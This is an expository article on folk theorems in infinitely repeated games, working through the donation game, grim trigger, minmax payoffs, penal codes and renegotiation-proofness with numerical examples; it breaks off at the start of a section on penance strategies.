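# Folk theorems and cooperation in infinitely repeated games

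## Repeated games and the terms needed to analyse them

Repeated games are economists' basic model of long-run relationships (Wolitzky 2024, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, MIT lecture slides). The same players face the same choice again and again, and each can base today's action on what the others did before. Economists use them to study collusion among firms, informal understandings between a company and its suppliers, and the credibility of governments; biologists use them to study how reciprocal help evolves. The best-known results about them are the folk theorems, which describe the outcomes that self-interested players can sustain when they care enough about the future.

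### The donation game

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* presents the game with a general cost c and benefit b, and treats it as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. With c = 1 and b = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

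| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players meet once. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 0 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

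Now suppose the players meet again tomorrow and the day after. Cooperating still lowers a player's payoff by 1 today, but the other player can now respond in later periods. Nowak (2026) points out in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* that a player who defects today may meet defection tomorrow, while one who cooperates may meet cooperation. Defecting can therefore gain a player 1 now but lose them 3 in each of many later periods. Whether this is enough to deter defection depends on how much the players value future payoffs and on whether the other player really would retaliate.

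### Strategies and payoffs over time

The stage game is the single game that the players repeat. A history is the record of everything that has happened up to some point, and a strategy is a plan that assigns an action (or a random choice between actions) to every possible history, including histories that could arise only if the player had already departed from the plan. Each round of the donation game has four possible outcomes, so a strategy must cover more than a million possible histories of ten rounds.

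To compare streams of payoffs, players weight them by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff next period counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two periods ahead counts δ² times as much, and so on. For payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and onwards, the average discounted payoff is

(1 - δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 - δ puts the discounted total on the same scale as a single period's payoff, because 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 - δ). A player who gets 2 in every period has an average discounted payoff of 2, and one who gets 3 in the first period and 0 ever after has an average of 3(1 - δ). The same calculation started from a later history gives the continuation payoff, which is the player's expected average payoff from the rest of the game.

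δ can represent both impatience and the chance that the game ends, and Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, combines the two. At an interest rate of ρ per period, a payoff next period is worth 1/(1 + ρ) of the same payoff now. If the game stops after each period with probability ω, a player receives the next period's payoff only with probability 1 - ω. Together these give δ = (1 - ω)/(1 + ρ), so an interest rate of 5% and a 10% chance of stopping make δ about 0.86. The chance of stopping therefore affects a perfectly patient player's behaviour exactly as impatience would in a game that cannot end.

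### Equilibrium, and why single deviations are enough

A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. This is a weak requirement in a repeated game because strategies need not be optimal after histories that never occur in equilibrium. An equilibrium can therefore rely on a threat that nobody would want to carry out, provided the threat deters deviation. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that no player can gain by deviating after any history, including those in which somebody has already deviated.

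Checking subgame perfection directly would require considering infinitely many alternative strategies after each of infinitely many histories. The one-shot deviation principle simplifies this. It is enough to show that no player, after any history, gains by changing the action in one period and then returning to the original strategy. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits the result to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the mathematics of one person's decisions over time. The result carries over to games because each player faces a one-person problem once the other players' strategies are given. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies subgame perfection with Bellman's principle of optimality, the corresponding requirement in single-agent planning and reinforcement learning.

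LSE's lecture notes *Repeated Games* explain the proof's two steps with a player named Sally. Suppose Sally has a profitable deviation that changes her action in finitely many places, and she undoes these changes one at a time, starting with the last. If undoing a change lowers her payoff, that change was profitable by itself, because everything after it already follows her original strategy. If not, she leaves it undone and moves to the change before it. Since she began with a gain and has only finitely many changes to undo, she must reach one that is profitable by itself.

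A deviation might instead change Sally's actions in infinitely many periods, but discounting makes the effect of distant periods small. Suppose that in the donation game with δ = 0.9, an endless deviation raises her average payoff by 0.1. Payoffs in any one period differ by at most 4, so the periods after the first 42 contribute at most 4 × 0.9⁴², or just under 0.05, to this gain. If she deviates only in the first 42 periods, she therefore keeps at least half of it. This shorter deviation is finite, so the first step applies to it.

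Without discounting, the one-shot deviation principle can fail. The LSE notes give an example in which a single player chooses a or b in every period of an infinite game and gets 1 for choosing a infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b gives 0, and no single switch to a improves on that, even though always choosing a gives 1. Ray rules out such cases with a continuity condition (two paths that agree for long enough must have nearly equal payoffs) and a consistency condition (improving the continuation of a path must improve the whole path). Discounted sums of payoffs satisfy both conditions.

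### Grim trigger in the donation game

The simplest strategy that can sustain cooperation is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. If both players adopt it, the one-shot deviation principle means we need to check only two situations.

Start with histories in which nobody has defected. A player who follows the strategy gets 2 in every period, for an average of 2. A player who defects gets 3 now, and since both players defect from then on, 0 in every later period. That averages 3(1 - δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

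2 ≥ 3(1 - δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

In every other history, somebody has defected, and both players defect forever for a payoff of 0. Cooperating for one period would lower a player's payoff by 1 in that period and change nothing afterwards, so neither player wants to cooperate, whatever the value of δ. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 0.3. At δ = 0.25, defecting yields more, 2.25 against 2. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, a game with δ = 1/3 lasts one and a half rounds on average. The threshold of 1/3 is low because the benefit is three times the cost. In a general donation game the threshold is c/b, so cooperation requires a δ close to 1 when the benefit is only slightly larger than the cost.

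Other versions of the prisoner's dilemma have other thresholds. In the LSE notes, mutual cooperation also gives each player 2 and a lone defector 3, but mutual defection gives 1, so the punishment is milder and the required δ rises to 1/2. Rasmusen uses payoffs of 7 for mutual cooperation, 8 for a lone defector and 0 for mutual defection, and gets 1/8. Neither calculation includes the lone cooperator's payoff, which, as Rasmusen observes, is irrelevant to a player deciding whether to be the one who defects.

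The word "anyone" in the definition of grim trigger is needed to make the strategy subgame-perfect. Suppose instead that each player cooperates until the *other* player defects, then defects forever. If nobody deviates, play is unchanged, and for δ ≥ 1/3 this variant is still a Nash equilibrium. But if Sally defects once, her opponent will defect forever, while under her own strategy she cooperates in the next period because her opponent has not yet defected. Cooperating would give her -1 and defecting would give her 0, so the variant is not subgame-perfect. Under the original wording, her own defection also triggers permanent defection, so she defects in the next period too.

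### What a known last round does

Everything so far assumed that another round might always follow. Suppose instead that the players know they will play exactly ten rounds. The tenth is the same as a one-shot game because nothing follows it, so both defect, whatever has happened before. In the ninth, both know that cooperating cannot prevent defection in the tenth, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, shows that mutual defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect outcome for any known, finite number of rounds.

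Rasmusen points out that constant defection is the only Nash equilibrium outcome of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, even without subgame perfection, though the argument is slightly different. If equilibrium play included cooperation in the last round, a player could gain by defecting there, since no later round remains for punishment. Once defection in the last round is certain, the same reasoning applies to the round before. Constant defection is still not the best reply to every strategy. Against an opponent who plays grim trigger for ten rounds, and ignoring discounting, constant defection earns 3 in total, while cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 21. This pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, however, because grim trigger is not a best reply to cooperating nine times and then defecting.

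The argument is logically valid, but people often don't behave as it predicts. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, acknowledge that both anecdotes and experiments suggest players cooperate when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation they discuss is that players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs or possible actions, which is enough for the argument to no longer hold.

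A known final period undermines cooperation, but a short expected length does not have the same effect. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly 8 periods with one that lasts 8 periods on average. After seven periods, the first game has one period left, while the second, if it has not ended, is still expected to last 8 more, and its players face the same situation as at the start. If the second game has a constant 1/8 chance of stopping after each period, patient players have a δ of 7/8, far above what grim trigger needs.

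Nor is an endless horizon enough by itself. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, construct a prisoner's dilemma that never ends but in which the discount factor declines over time towards 1/2. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 0. If a lone defector gets 5, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome, however slowly the discount factor declines. If a lone defector gets 4, players can sustain cooperation when the decline is slow enough. The grim-trigger calculation shows where the difference comes from: at δ = 1/2, a single defection is worth 2.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, against 2 for cooperating. The donation game would survive the same decline, since 1/2 is still above 1/3. It would not survive a chance of stopping that rises towards certainty, as a mortality rate might. (An endless horizon is not always necessary either,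 because some stage games with several equilibria allow cooperation over a finite number of rounds.)

### Feasible and individually rational payoffs

Players can do more than always cooperate or always defect. They might take turns, cooperate two times out of three, or let one player give more than the other. The feasible payoffs are all the combinations they can obtain by mixing or alternating among the outcomes of the stage game.

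In the donation game, these form a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (3, -1), (2, 2) and (-1, 3). If player 1 cooperates in a fraction x of the periods and player 2 in a fraction y, then, ignoring discounting, player 1 averages 3y - x and player 2 averages 3x - y. Letting x and y range from 0 to 1 gives every point in the parallelogram.

Discounting complicates this a little. Players who take turns cooperating should get 1 each, but at δ = 0.9 the one whose partner cooperates first averages about 1.11 and the other about 0.89. Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the problem by letting players condition their actions on a public random device, which is in effect a coin toss that everyone sees.

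A player would not accept a feasible payoff below his or her minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. It equals the smallest payoff that the player's best reply earns across all the things the others might do. In the donation game, the harshest thing an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is also to defect, so the minmax payoff is 0, the same as the payoff of the one-shot equilibrium. In many other games the minmax payoff is lower than the one-shot equilibrium payoff, which allows punishments harsher than a return to one-shot play.

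A payoff is individually rational if it is at least as high as the player's minmax payoff, and strictly so if it is higher. Fudenberg and Maskin reserve the term for the strict case. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less than the minmax payoff on average, because the player could play a best response in every period. Rasmusen stresses that a player may still accept less than the minmax payoff for a while if later periods make up for it.

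For the donation game, individual rationality requires both 3y - x and 3x - y to be at least 0, so each player must cooperate at least a third as often as the other. This cuts off the two outer tips of the parallelogram and leaves a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3), which is two-thirds of the original area. The region includes equal cooperation at (2, 2) and also very unequal arrangements. For example, if player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates only 40% of the time, player 1 gets 2.6 and player 2 gets 0.2.

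### What players see

Grim trigger works only if players can detect a defection, so the analysis of a repeated game also depends on its monitoring, meaning what the players learn about each other's past actions. Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every action, as this section has assumed. Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of past actions. In Wolitzky's example, firms choose how much to produce and then observe a common market price, which also varies with random demand. Under private monitoring, each player sees their own noisy signal, as when firms set prices and each observes only its own sales.

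## Folk theorems when every past action is observed

Grim trigger sustains equal cooperation in the donation game, but equal cooperation is only one of many feasible and individually rational outcomes. A folk theorem is a result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any of these outcomes in equilibrium, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minmax payoff. The name refers to the lack of an author, since game theorists knew the basic version in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

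Equilibrium payoffs have to be feasible and individually rational. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, find it surprising that these are very nearly the only requirements. The proof requires a punishment for every possible deviation, and versions of the theorem differ mainly in what the punishment is and whether the players would really carry it out.

### Permanent punishment

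The basic version concerns Nash equilibrium. For any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minmax payoff, the players follow a pattern of actions that produces those payoffs. If one player deviates, the others minmax that player forever. If two players deviate at once, everyone ignores it, because an equilibrium only has to deter deviations by one player at a time. A player who deviates gains in one period and loses in every later period, so deviating is not worthwhile when δ is close enough to 1.

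In the donation game, a player minmaxes the other by defecting. A player who defects instead of cooperating saves 1 in that round and then gives up an average payoff of v in all later rounds. This is not worth doing if δv ≥ 1 - δ, that is, if δ ≥ 1/(1 + v), so a player who gets less from an arrangement has to be more patient. With equal cooperation v is 2, which gives the familiar threshold of 1/3. If player 2 always cooperates but player 1 cooperates only 40% of the time, as decided by a public coin toss each round, player 2 gets only 0.2 on average and will cooperate only if δ is at least 5/6.

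This version has a weakness that does not show up in the donation game, because the action there that hurts the other player most is also the best one for the player who takes it. Suppose players have a third action, harm, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 2.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 | -3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 | -2, -1 |
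| **Harm** | 2, -3 | -1, -2 | -3, -3 |

Defecting is still dominant, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the stage game. But the minmax payoff has fallen from 0 to -2, since a player facing harm can do no better than defect and lose 2. If defecting leads to permanent harm, it yields 3(1 - δ) - 2δ on average, so cooperating is at least as good once δ reaches 1/5, down from 1/3. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but the threat isn't credible, because the punisher would lose 1 in every round forever and would do better by defecting.

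### Players who do not discount

The first folk theorems with credible punishments assumed no discounting. Aumann and Shapley (1994) proved one in *Long-term competition*, a work on international rivalry that had circulated since 1976, and Ariel Rubinstein proved others in 1977 and 1979. An undiscounted sum of infinitely many payoffs may not exist, so these theorems need another way to compare streams of payoffs. Under the limit-of-means criterion, players care only about their long-run average payoff. Under the overtaking criterion, they prefer one stream to another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Getting 3 once and 2 in every later period is better than always getting 2 under overtaking, but no better under limit of means.

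In both cases, the other players minmax a deviator only long enough to wipe out the gain, and then everyone returns to the original pattern. Under limit of means, the punishers are willing to do this because a punishment of finite length does not affect their long-run average payoff. Under overtaking, they do care about the payoffs they lose while punishing, so they too must face punishment if they shirk. Anyone who shirks in carrying out that second punishment must also be punished, and so on without end.

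Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which this chain breaks if players discount at all. Two players each choose a mild or a harsh action. Each gets 1 if both are mild and -1 if both are harsh. If only one is harsh, that player gets -2 and the other gets 0. The minmax payoff is 0, so a folk theorem must cover an arrangement in which both are mild 55% of the time and both are harsh 45% of the time, which gives each an average of 0.1.

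A player who is supposed to be harsh gains 1 by being mild. The punishment for this holds the player to 0, which is only 0.1 worse per round than usual, so without discounting it must last at least 11 rounds. During those rounds the punisher loses 2 a round. Deterring the punisher from shirking takes a further punishment of at least 241 rounds, and enforcing that punishment takes another of at least 5,071 rounds. Infinitely patient players can sustain this chain of punishments. But at any δ below 1, even a permanent loss of 0.1 per round has a finite present value, so at some point in the chain the punisher would lose more by punishing than by suffering any threatened punishment.

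### Reverting to a stage-game equilibrium

James Friedman had avoided the problem in 1971 with a result that covers fewer outcomes. After any deviation, the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game, as they do under grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma. The threat is credible for the same reason, and it sustains any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the stage-game equilibrium does.

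Permanent reversion to the one-shot equilibrium is sometimes the harshest punishment possible. Ray's 2006 lecture notes apply it to n firms that sell the same product at the same constant unit cost and compete on price. The firm with the lowest price serves the whole market, so profits in the one-shot equilibrium are zero, which is also the minmax payoff. A firm in a cartel earns a share 1/n of the joint profit in every period, while one that slightly undercuts its rivals earns nearly all of it once and nothing afterwards. The cartel holds if the discount factor δ is at least 1 - 1/n, for any agreed price up to the monopoly price. This threshold is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

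When firms choose quantities instead of prices, they earn positive profits in the one-shot equilibrium, but rivals could push a firm's profits lower by flooding the market. Similarly, in the donation game with harm, players can push each other below the payoff of 0 that they get from mutual defection. Reverting to mutual defection sustains cooperation only when δ is at least 1/3, and it cannot sustain any arrangement in which a player gets less than 0.

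### Two players: a joint punishment, then a return

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) extended Friedman's result to the full set of individually rational payoffs. In their two-player strategies, a deviation by either player triggers punishment for both. Each player minmaxes the other for a fixed number of periods, N, and then they return to the original pattern. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it.

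Let v be a player's payoff in the original pattern, b the best payoff available to the player in any single period, and m the payoff while both are minmaxing. Put the minmax payoff at 0. A player's average payoff from the start of the punishment is

w = (1 - δᴺ)m + δᴺv.

Nobody leaves the original pattern if v is at least (1 - δ)b + δw, so the punishment must be long enough to make w sufficiently low. Nobody resists the punishment if w is at least 0, so it must also be short enough to keep w from being negative. A player who resists faces a minmaxing opponent and gets at most 0 in that period, after which the punishment restarts and is worth w again. Resisting therefore yields at most δw, which is no better than w when w is not negative. Both conditions can be met when δ is close to 1, because the one-period gain then carries so little weight that w need only be slightly below v.

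One round is enough in the donation game with harm. If someone defects, both players harm each other once, at a payoff of -3 each, and then cooperate again. This punishment is worth -3(1 - δ) + 2δ, or -3 + 5δ. Both requirements hold exactly when δ is at least 1/5, which is the same threshold that the empty threat of permanent harm seemed to offer. At δ = 0.9, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.65. Once the punishment has begun, going through with it yields 1.5 and refusing yields 1.15. (Both players would be better off skipping it, which raises the separate question of whether they would agree to do so.)

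The same method deals with the mild and harsh actions. After any deviation, both players are harsh for one round and then resume, instead of punishing for thousands of rounds. This works whenever δ is at least 10/11.

Two patient players can also get stuck with an outcome considerably worse than permanent defection. Suppose the players of the donation game toss a fair public coin to decide whether to harm each other or both defect. They average -1.5 each, which is above the minmax payoff of -2. If one round of mutual harm follows any deviation, this is an equilibrium for every δ of at least 2/3.

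### Three or more players: rewards for punishers

With more than two players, mutual minmaxing may be impossible, because the actions that hold player 1 to the minmax payoff might give player 2 a high payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore punish only the deviator. If player j deviates, the others minmax j for long enough to remove the gain. Then everyone moves permanently to a new pattern of play, in which each player except j gets a small bonus as compensation for the punishment phase. If any player k deviates during or after the punishment, a new punishment begins with k as its target.

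Player j has no reason to resist, since resisting earns at most the minmax payoff in that period and postpones the end of the punishment. A punisher who shirks may avoid some losses for a few periods, but then becomes the next target and forgoes the bonus in every period after that. When δ is close enough to 1, even a small permanent bonus outweighs any finite loss.

The proof can require a δ very close to 1. In Ray's version, suppose minmax payoffs are 0, no payoff in the stage game is larger than 3 in absolute value, everyone's target payoff is at least 1 and the bonus is 0.1. Three rounds of punishment then suffice, but the proof guarantees an equilibrium only when δ is at least about 0.996. Actual thresholds can be far lower, because the proof treats every gain and loss as the largest possible in the game.

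The bonus has to reach everyone except the deviator, whoever that is. The players must therefore be able to change one player's payoff without a matching change in the others'. Fudenberg and Maskin ensure this by assuming full dimensionality, meaning that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid, not a flat sheet or a line. The two-player theorem does not need this assumption.

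### Punishments that involve chance

Some punishments work best when the target cannot predict them. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player who knows the opponent's choice always wins, but wins only half the time if the opponent tosses a fair coin. Minmax payoffs are often lower when punishers can randomise, so a folk theorem that allows random punishments covers more outcomes.

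When a punisher randomises, the other players see only the action taken, not the probabilities used to choose it. If one of the actions gives the punisher a higher payoff, the punisher can take it every time and claim the choice was random. The two-player and many-player arguments above avoid this problem by assuming either that everyone can observe the probabilities or that nobody needs to randomise.

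Fudenberg and Maskin remove the assumption by adjusting the later bonus. If a punisher gains by taking actions with higher payoffs during the punishment, the others reduce that punisher's bonus afterwards by enough to cancel the gain. The punisher's total is then the same whichever of the prescribed actions came up, so the punisher is willing to choose among them at random. If an action gives the punisher 1 more in the last round of the punishment, the bonus must shrink by (1 - δ)/δ per round from then on, which is about 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and 0.01 at δ = 0.99. For patient players, this reduction is small enough to leave the bonus positive. Everyone can see an action outside the prescribed set, and the others punish it in the usual way.

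### When players' interests coincide

Without full dimensionality, the folk theorem can fail, as Fudenberg and Maskin show with a three-player game. Each player chooses left or right, and everyone gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different sides, so the minmax payoff is 0, and a folk theorem would have to cover every payoff between 0 and 1. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, for any δ below 1.

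The proof first shows that, whatever the players are supposed to do in a given round, at least one of them can secure 1/4 in that round. Each player chooses left with probability either at least 1/2 or at most 1/2, so at least two of the three players must fall into the same category. Suppose two players choose left with probability at least 1/2. Then the third can choose left too, and all three match with probability at least 1/4.

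Let α be the lowest payoff in any equilibrium. (If no equilibrium attains it, the same argument works with equilibria that come arbitrarily close.) In the first round of the equilibrium that yields α, some player can get at least 1/4 by deviating, and that player's payoff from then on is at least α. For this player not to deviate, α must be at least (1 - δ)/4 + δα, which simplifies to α ≥ 1/4. If every player tosses a fair coin, which is an equilibrium of the stage game, the payoff is exactly 1/4.

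The usual construction fails here because players cannot punish the deviator without hurting themselves equally, or reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. If the players do not discount, the theorem of Aumann and Shapley and of Rubinstein still applies, and payoffs near 0 are equilibrium payoffs. The set of equilibrium payoffs therefore jumps at δ = 1, and the undiscounted game is a poor guide to one with very patient players.

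Abreu and colleagues found that players' interests need not differ as much as full dimensionality requires. It is enough that no two players have equivalent utilities, meaning that one player's payoffs are never just another's multiplied by a positive number, with or without a constant added. Three players who divide a fixed sum satisfy this condition, although their feasible payoffs lie in a plane and so violate full dimensionality.

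Full dimensionality allows the players to set everyone's payoff separately after a deviation. But since an equilibrium has to deter only one deviator at a time, the proof needs something weaker: for each player i, an outcome that is worse for i than the outcomes that follow other players' deviations. Abreu and colleagues build these outcomes by a neat averaging argument. For every pair of players whose interests are not equivalent, there are two feasible outcomes that the pair rank in opposite orders. Collect these outcomes for all pairs and fix a list of decreasing weights. To get the outcome for player i, rank the collection from i's worst to i's best and average it, with the largest weight on the worst. Every player's outcome uses the same weights, but only i's own puts them in the order that is worst for i. (The paper also repairs a minor slip in the 1986 proof, which had overlooked targets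 on the lower edge of the feasible set.)

This condition is close to the weakest possible. Abreu and colleagues prove that it is necessary in games where no two players can be at or below their lowest individually rational payoffs at the same time. In work from 1993 and 1994, Quan Wen extended the folk theorem to games that violate the condition by replacing a player's minmax payoff with an effective minmax payoff, the lowest level to which play can push the best-placed member of a group with equivalent utilities. In the matching game that level is 1/4, and patient players can sustain any payoff above it.

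### One punishment for each player

The theorems so far describe what happens as δ approaches 1. But someone studying a particular cartel or partnership wants to know what the players can sustain at their particular δ. This seems very hard to work out because there are so many possible strategies, and the response to a deviation could depend on its size, its timing and everything that happened before it.

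Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that almost all of this complexity is unnecessary. With n players, any path of play that a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce is also the outcome of a strategy profile that specifies only n + 1 paths: the one the players mean to follow and one punishment path for each player. Whenever player i deviates from any path, including i's own punishment, the players start i's punishment path from the beginning. Abreu calls the collection of punishment paths a simple penal code.

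The reasoning is short. With discounting, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. Take any other equilibrium, keep the path that the players follow, and replace whatever came after a deviation by player i with the equilibrium that is worst for i. Deviating is now no more attractive than it was, so the path survives. The same replacement works inside the worst equilibrium itself, which is why restarting a punishment is enough to enforce it. To find out whether a path is sustainable at a given δ, one only has to check that at every date

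the player's continuation payoff ≥ (1 - δ) × (the best one-period payoff from deviating) + δ × (the player's worst equilibrium payoff).

The problem therefore reduces to finding n worst payoffs, which Ray warns may be hard to compute in practice. Ray works through Abreu's example, in which two firms choose low, medium or high output.

| | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
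| **Medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | -4, 5 |
| **High** | 7, 0 | 5, -4 | -15, -15 |

The firms would like to keep output low and earn 10 each. In the one-shot equilibrium both choose medium and earn 7. The minmax payoff is 0, which a firm gets by choosing low while its rival chooses high. Several punishments can protect an agreement to keep output low, and how patient the firms must be depends on which one they use.

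| Punishment after a deviation | Smallest δ that works |
| --- | --- |
| Both choose medium forever | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Both choose high once, then return to low | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| The deviator chooses medium and the rival high once; then the deviator chooses low and the rival medium forever | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 |
| The deviator chooses low and the rival high forever | 8/15 ≈ 0.533 |

Some of these punishments require the deviator's cooperation. When the deviator must choose medium against high output, it loses 4, which it could avoid by switching to low. It accepts the loss because switching would restart the punishment in the next period and delay the higher payoffs that follow. Where the rival chooses high forever, the deviator is already playing its best response, but the rival has an incentive to deviate. The rival earns 7 and could get 15 for one period by choosing medium, but would then be punished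 and earn 0 forever. Deviating is unprofitable when 7 ≥ 15(1 - δ), or δ ≥ 8/15.

No punishment can push a firm below its minmax payoff, so this last penal code is the best possible when δ is at least 8/15. At those values, the firms lose nothing by having to make their threats credible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) prove more generally, in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, that if at a given δ each player has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that yields exactly their minmax payoff, then Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria give the same set of payoffs at that δ. The donation game meets this condition at every δ, because permanent defection yields 0. Other games often, but not always, meet it once δ is close enough to 1.

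Simple penal codes work when the players move simultaneously within each period, but *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) shows that they can fail when one player moves after seeing what another did. In the paper's example, player 1 can betray player 2 in two ways, and both then play a second period in which their payoffs are always equal and lie between 1 and 5. After one kind of betrayal, player 2 can retaliate immediately, but doing so lowers player 2's own payoff. The second-period payoff must then be at least 3 for player 2 to be willing to retaliate, and at most 4 for the punishment to deter player 1. After the other kind of betrayal, player 2 cannot retaliate, and only a second-period payoff of 2 or less deters player 1. No single second-period payoff meets both requirements, so the players need a different punishment for each kind of betrayal.

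### Games with a known last round

Backward induction rules out cooperation in the finitely repeated donation game because the last round has only one equilibrium. Cooperation can be possible when the stage game has several equilibria, because players can make their choice among them depend on earlier play. In Ray's two-round example, mutual cooperation pays each player 5, and the best deviation pays 6. The stage game also has a good equilibrium that pays each player 4 and a bad one that pays 1. The players cooperate in round one, then play the good equilibrium in round two if no one deviated and the bad one otherwise. Cooperating yields 5 + 4δ and deviating yields 6 + δ, so cooperation in the first round is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3.

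Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, turned this idea into a folk theorem. If every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, and the conditions for the infinite-horizon theorem hold, then players can come as close as they like to any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a long enough finite game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains how the proof works. The game ends with a closing phase in which the players rotate through each player's best stage-game equilibrium. If a player deviates shortly before or during this phase, everyone switches to that player's worst equilibrium until the end. Earlier deviations bring the same punishments as in an infinite game, because there is still time to carry them out. The closing phase has a fixed length, so it hardly affects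 average payoffs in a very long game.

Smith also shows that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. In his three-player example, players 1 and 2 get 2 in every stage-game equilibrium, while player 3 gets 2 in some and 3 in others. The group can therefore threaten player 3 with the worse equilibria at the end of the game, which makes player 3 willing to take an unattractive action for a number of rounds before that. While player 3 does so, the other two are in effect playing a different game, whose equilibrium gives player 2 only 1. The group can use this lower payoff to threaten player 2, and once it can threaten both players 2 and 3, it can threaten player 1 too. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only in games of at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only in games of at least 19.

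If no such chain can reach a player, that player gets the same payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts. This is true of both players in the donation game.

Benoît and Krishna later used the same idea to connect the finite and infinite theorems. They treat any repeated game as a finite game followed by an end-game, and show that a folk theorem holds whenever the end-game has equilibria that can threaten each player with a large enough loss. The infinitely repeated donation game fits this description. After any finite number of rounds, the players can still either cooperate under grim trigger or defect forever. The difference is worth 2/(1 - δ) in total to each player, which grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

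## Whether players would renegotiate a punishment

Subgame perfection rules out threats that a single player would refuse to carry out, but it allows threats that all the players would rather abandon together. Grim trigger relies on such a threat. After a defection in the donation game, both players defect forever and get 0, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But if they agreed to ignore the defection and start again, both could get 2 in every later round.

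The argument against grim trigger assumes that the players can talk after every round. Past payoffs can't be changed, so the game that remains after a defection is identical to the one they started. If an agreement to cooperate was believable at the start, it is still believable, and since both players prefer it to permanent defection, they will make it again. A player who foresees this expects 3 from defecting today and 2 in every later round, which is better than 2 throughout. The threat of permanent defection therefore deters nobody, so the original agreement to cooperate was not believable.

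Players can end up worse off when they are able to talk between rounds. Ray's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) shows this with another two-round game that can end in a good or a bad equilibrium. Each player gets 4 from mutual cooperation, 3 from the good equilibrium and 1 from the bad one. If the players can't talk between rounds, the threat of the bad equilibrium sustains cooperation in the first round when δ is at least 1/2. If they can talk, they will never choose the bad equilibrium, so nothing deters deviation, and they each get 3 in the first round instead of 4.

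### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

The standard definitions come from *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989). A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than another of its continuations. Grim trigger fails because its continuations include both cooperation and permanent defection, and both players prefer cooperation. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* and called it internal consistency.

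Under this definition, past play can still determine which of several continuations the players follow, as long as they disagree about which is better. If past play had no effect, players could not threaten each other, and repetition would not help them cooperate.

The weak condition is easy to satisfy. Constant defection meets it because it has only one continuation, so there are no others to compare it with. But both players would prefer a cooperative equilibrium, and might well switch to one if it were itself renegotiation-proof. Farrell and Maskin therefore call a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

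Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, but Bernheim and Ray's alternative always exists. Under it, players can keep to one internally consistent set of equilibria even if they both prefer an equilibrium in a second set. This requires a chain of similar comparisons leading from the second set back to the first, because the second set is then open to the same kind of objection.

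### Penance in the donation game

The donation game has a punishment that the players would not both want to cancel. They start by cooperating. If one player defects, that player does penance in the next round by cooperating while the other defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If the defector refuses, the penance starts again in the following round. The players ignore simultaneous deviations.

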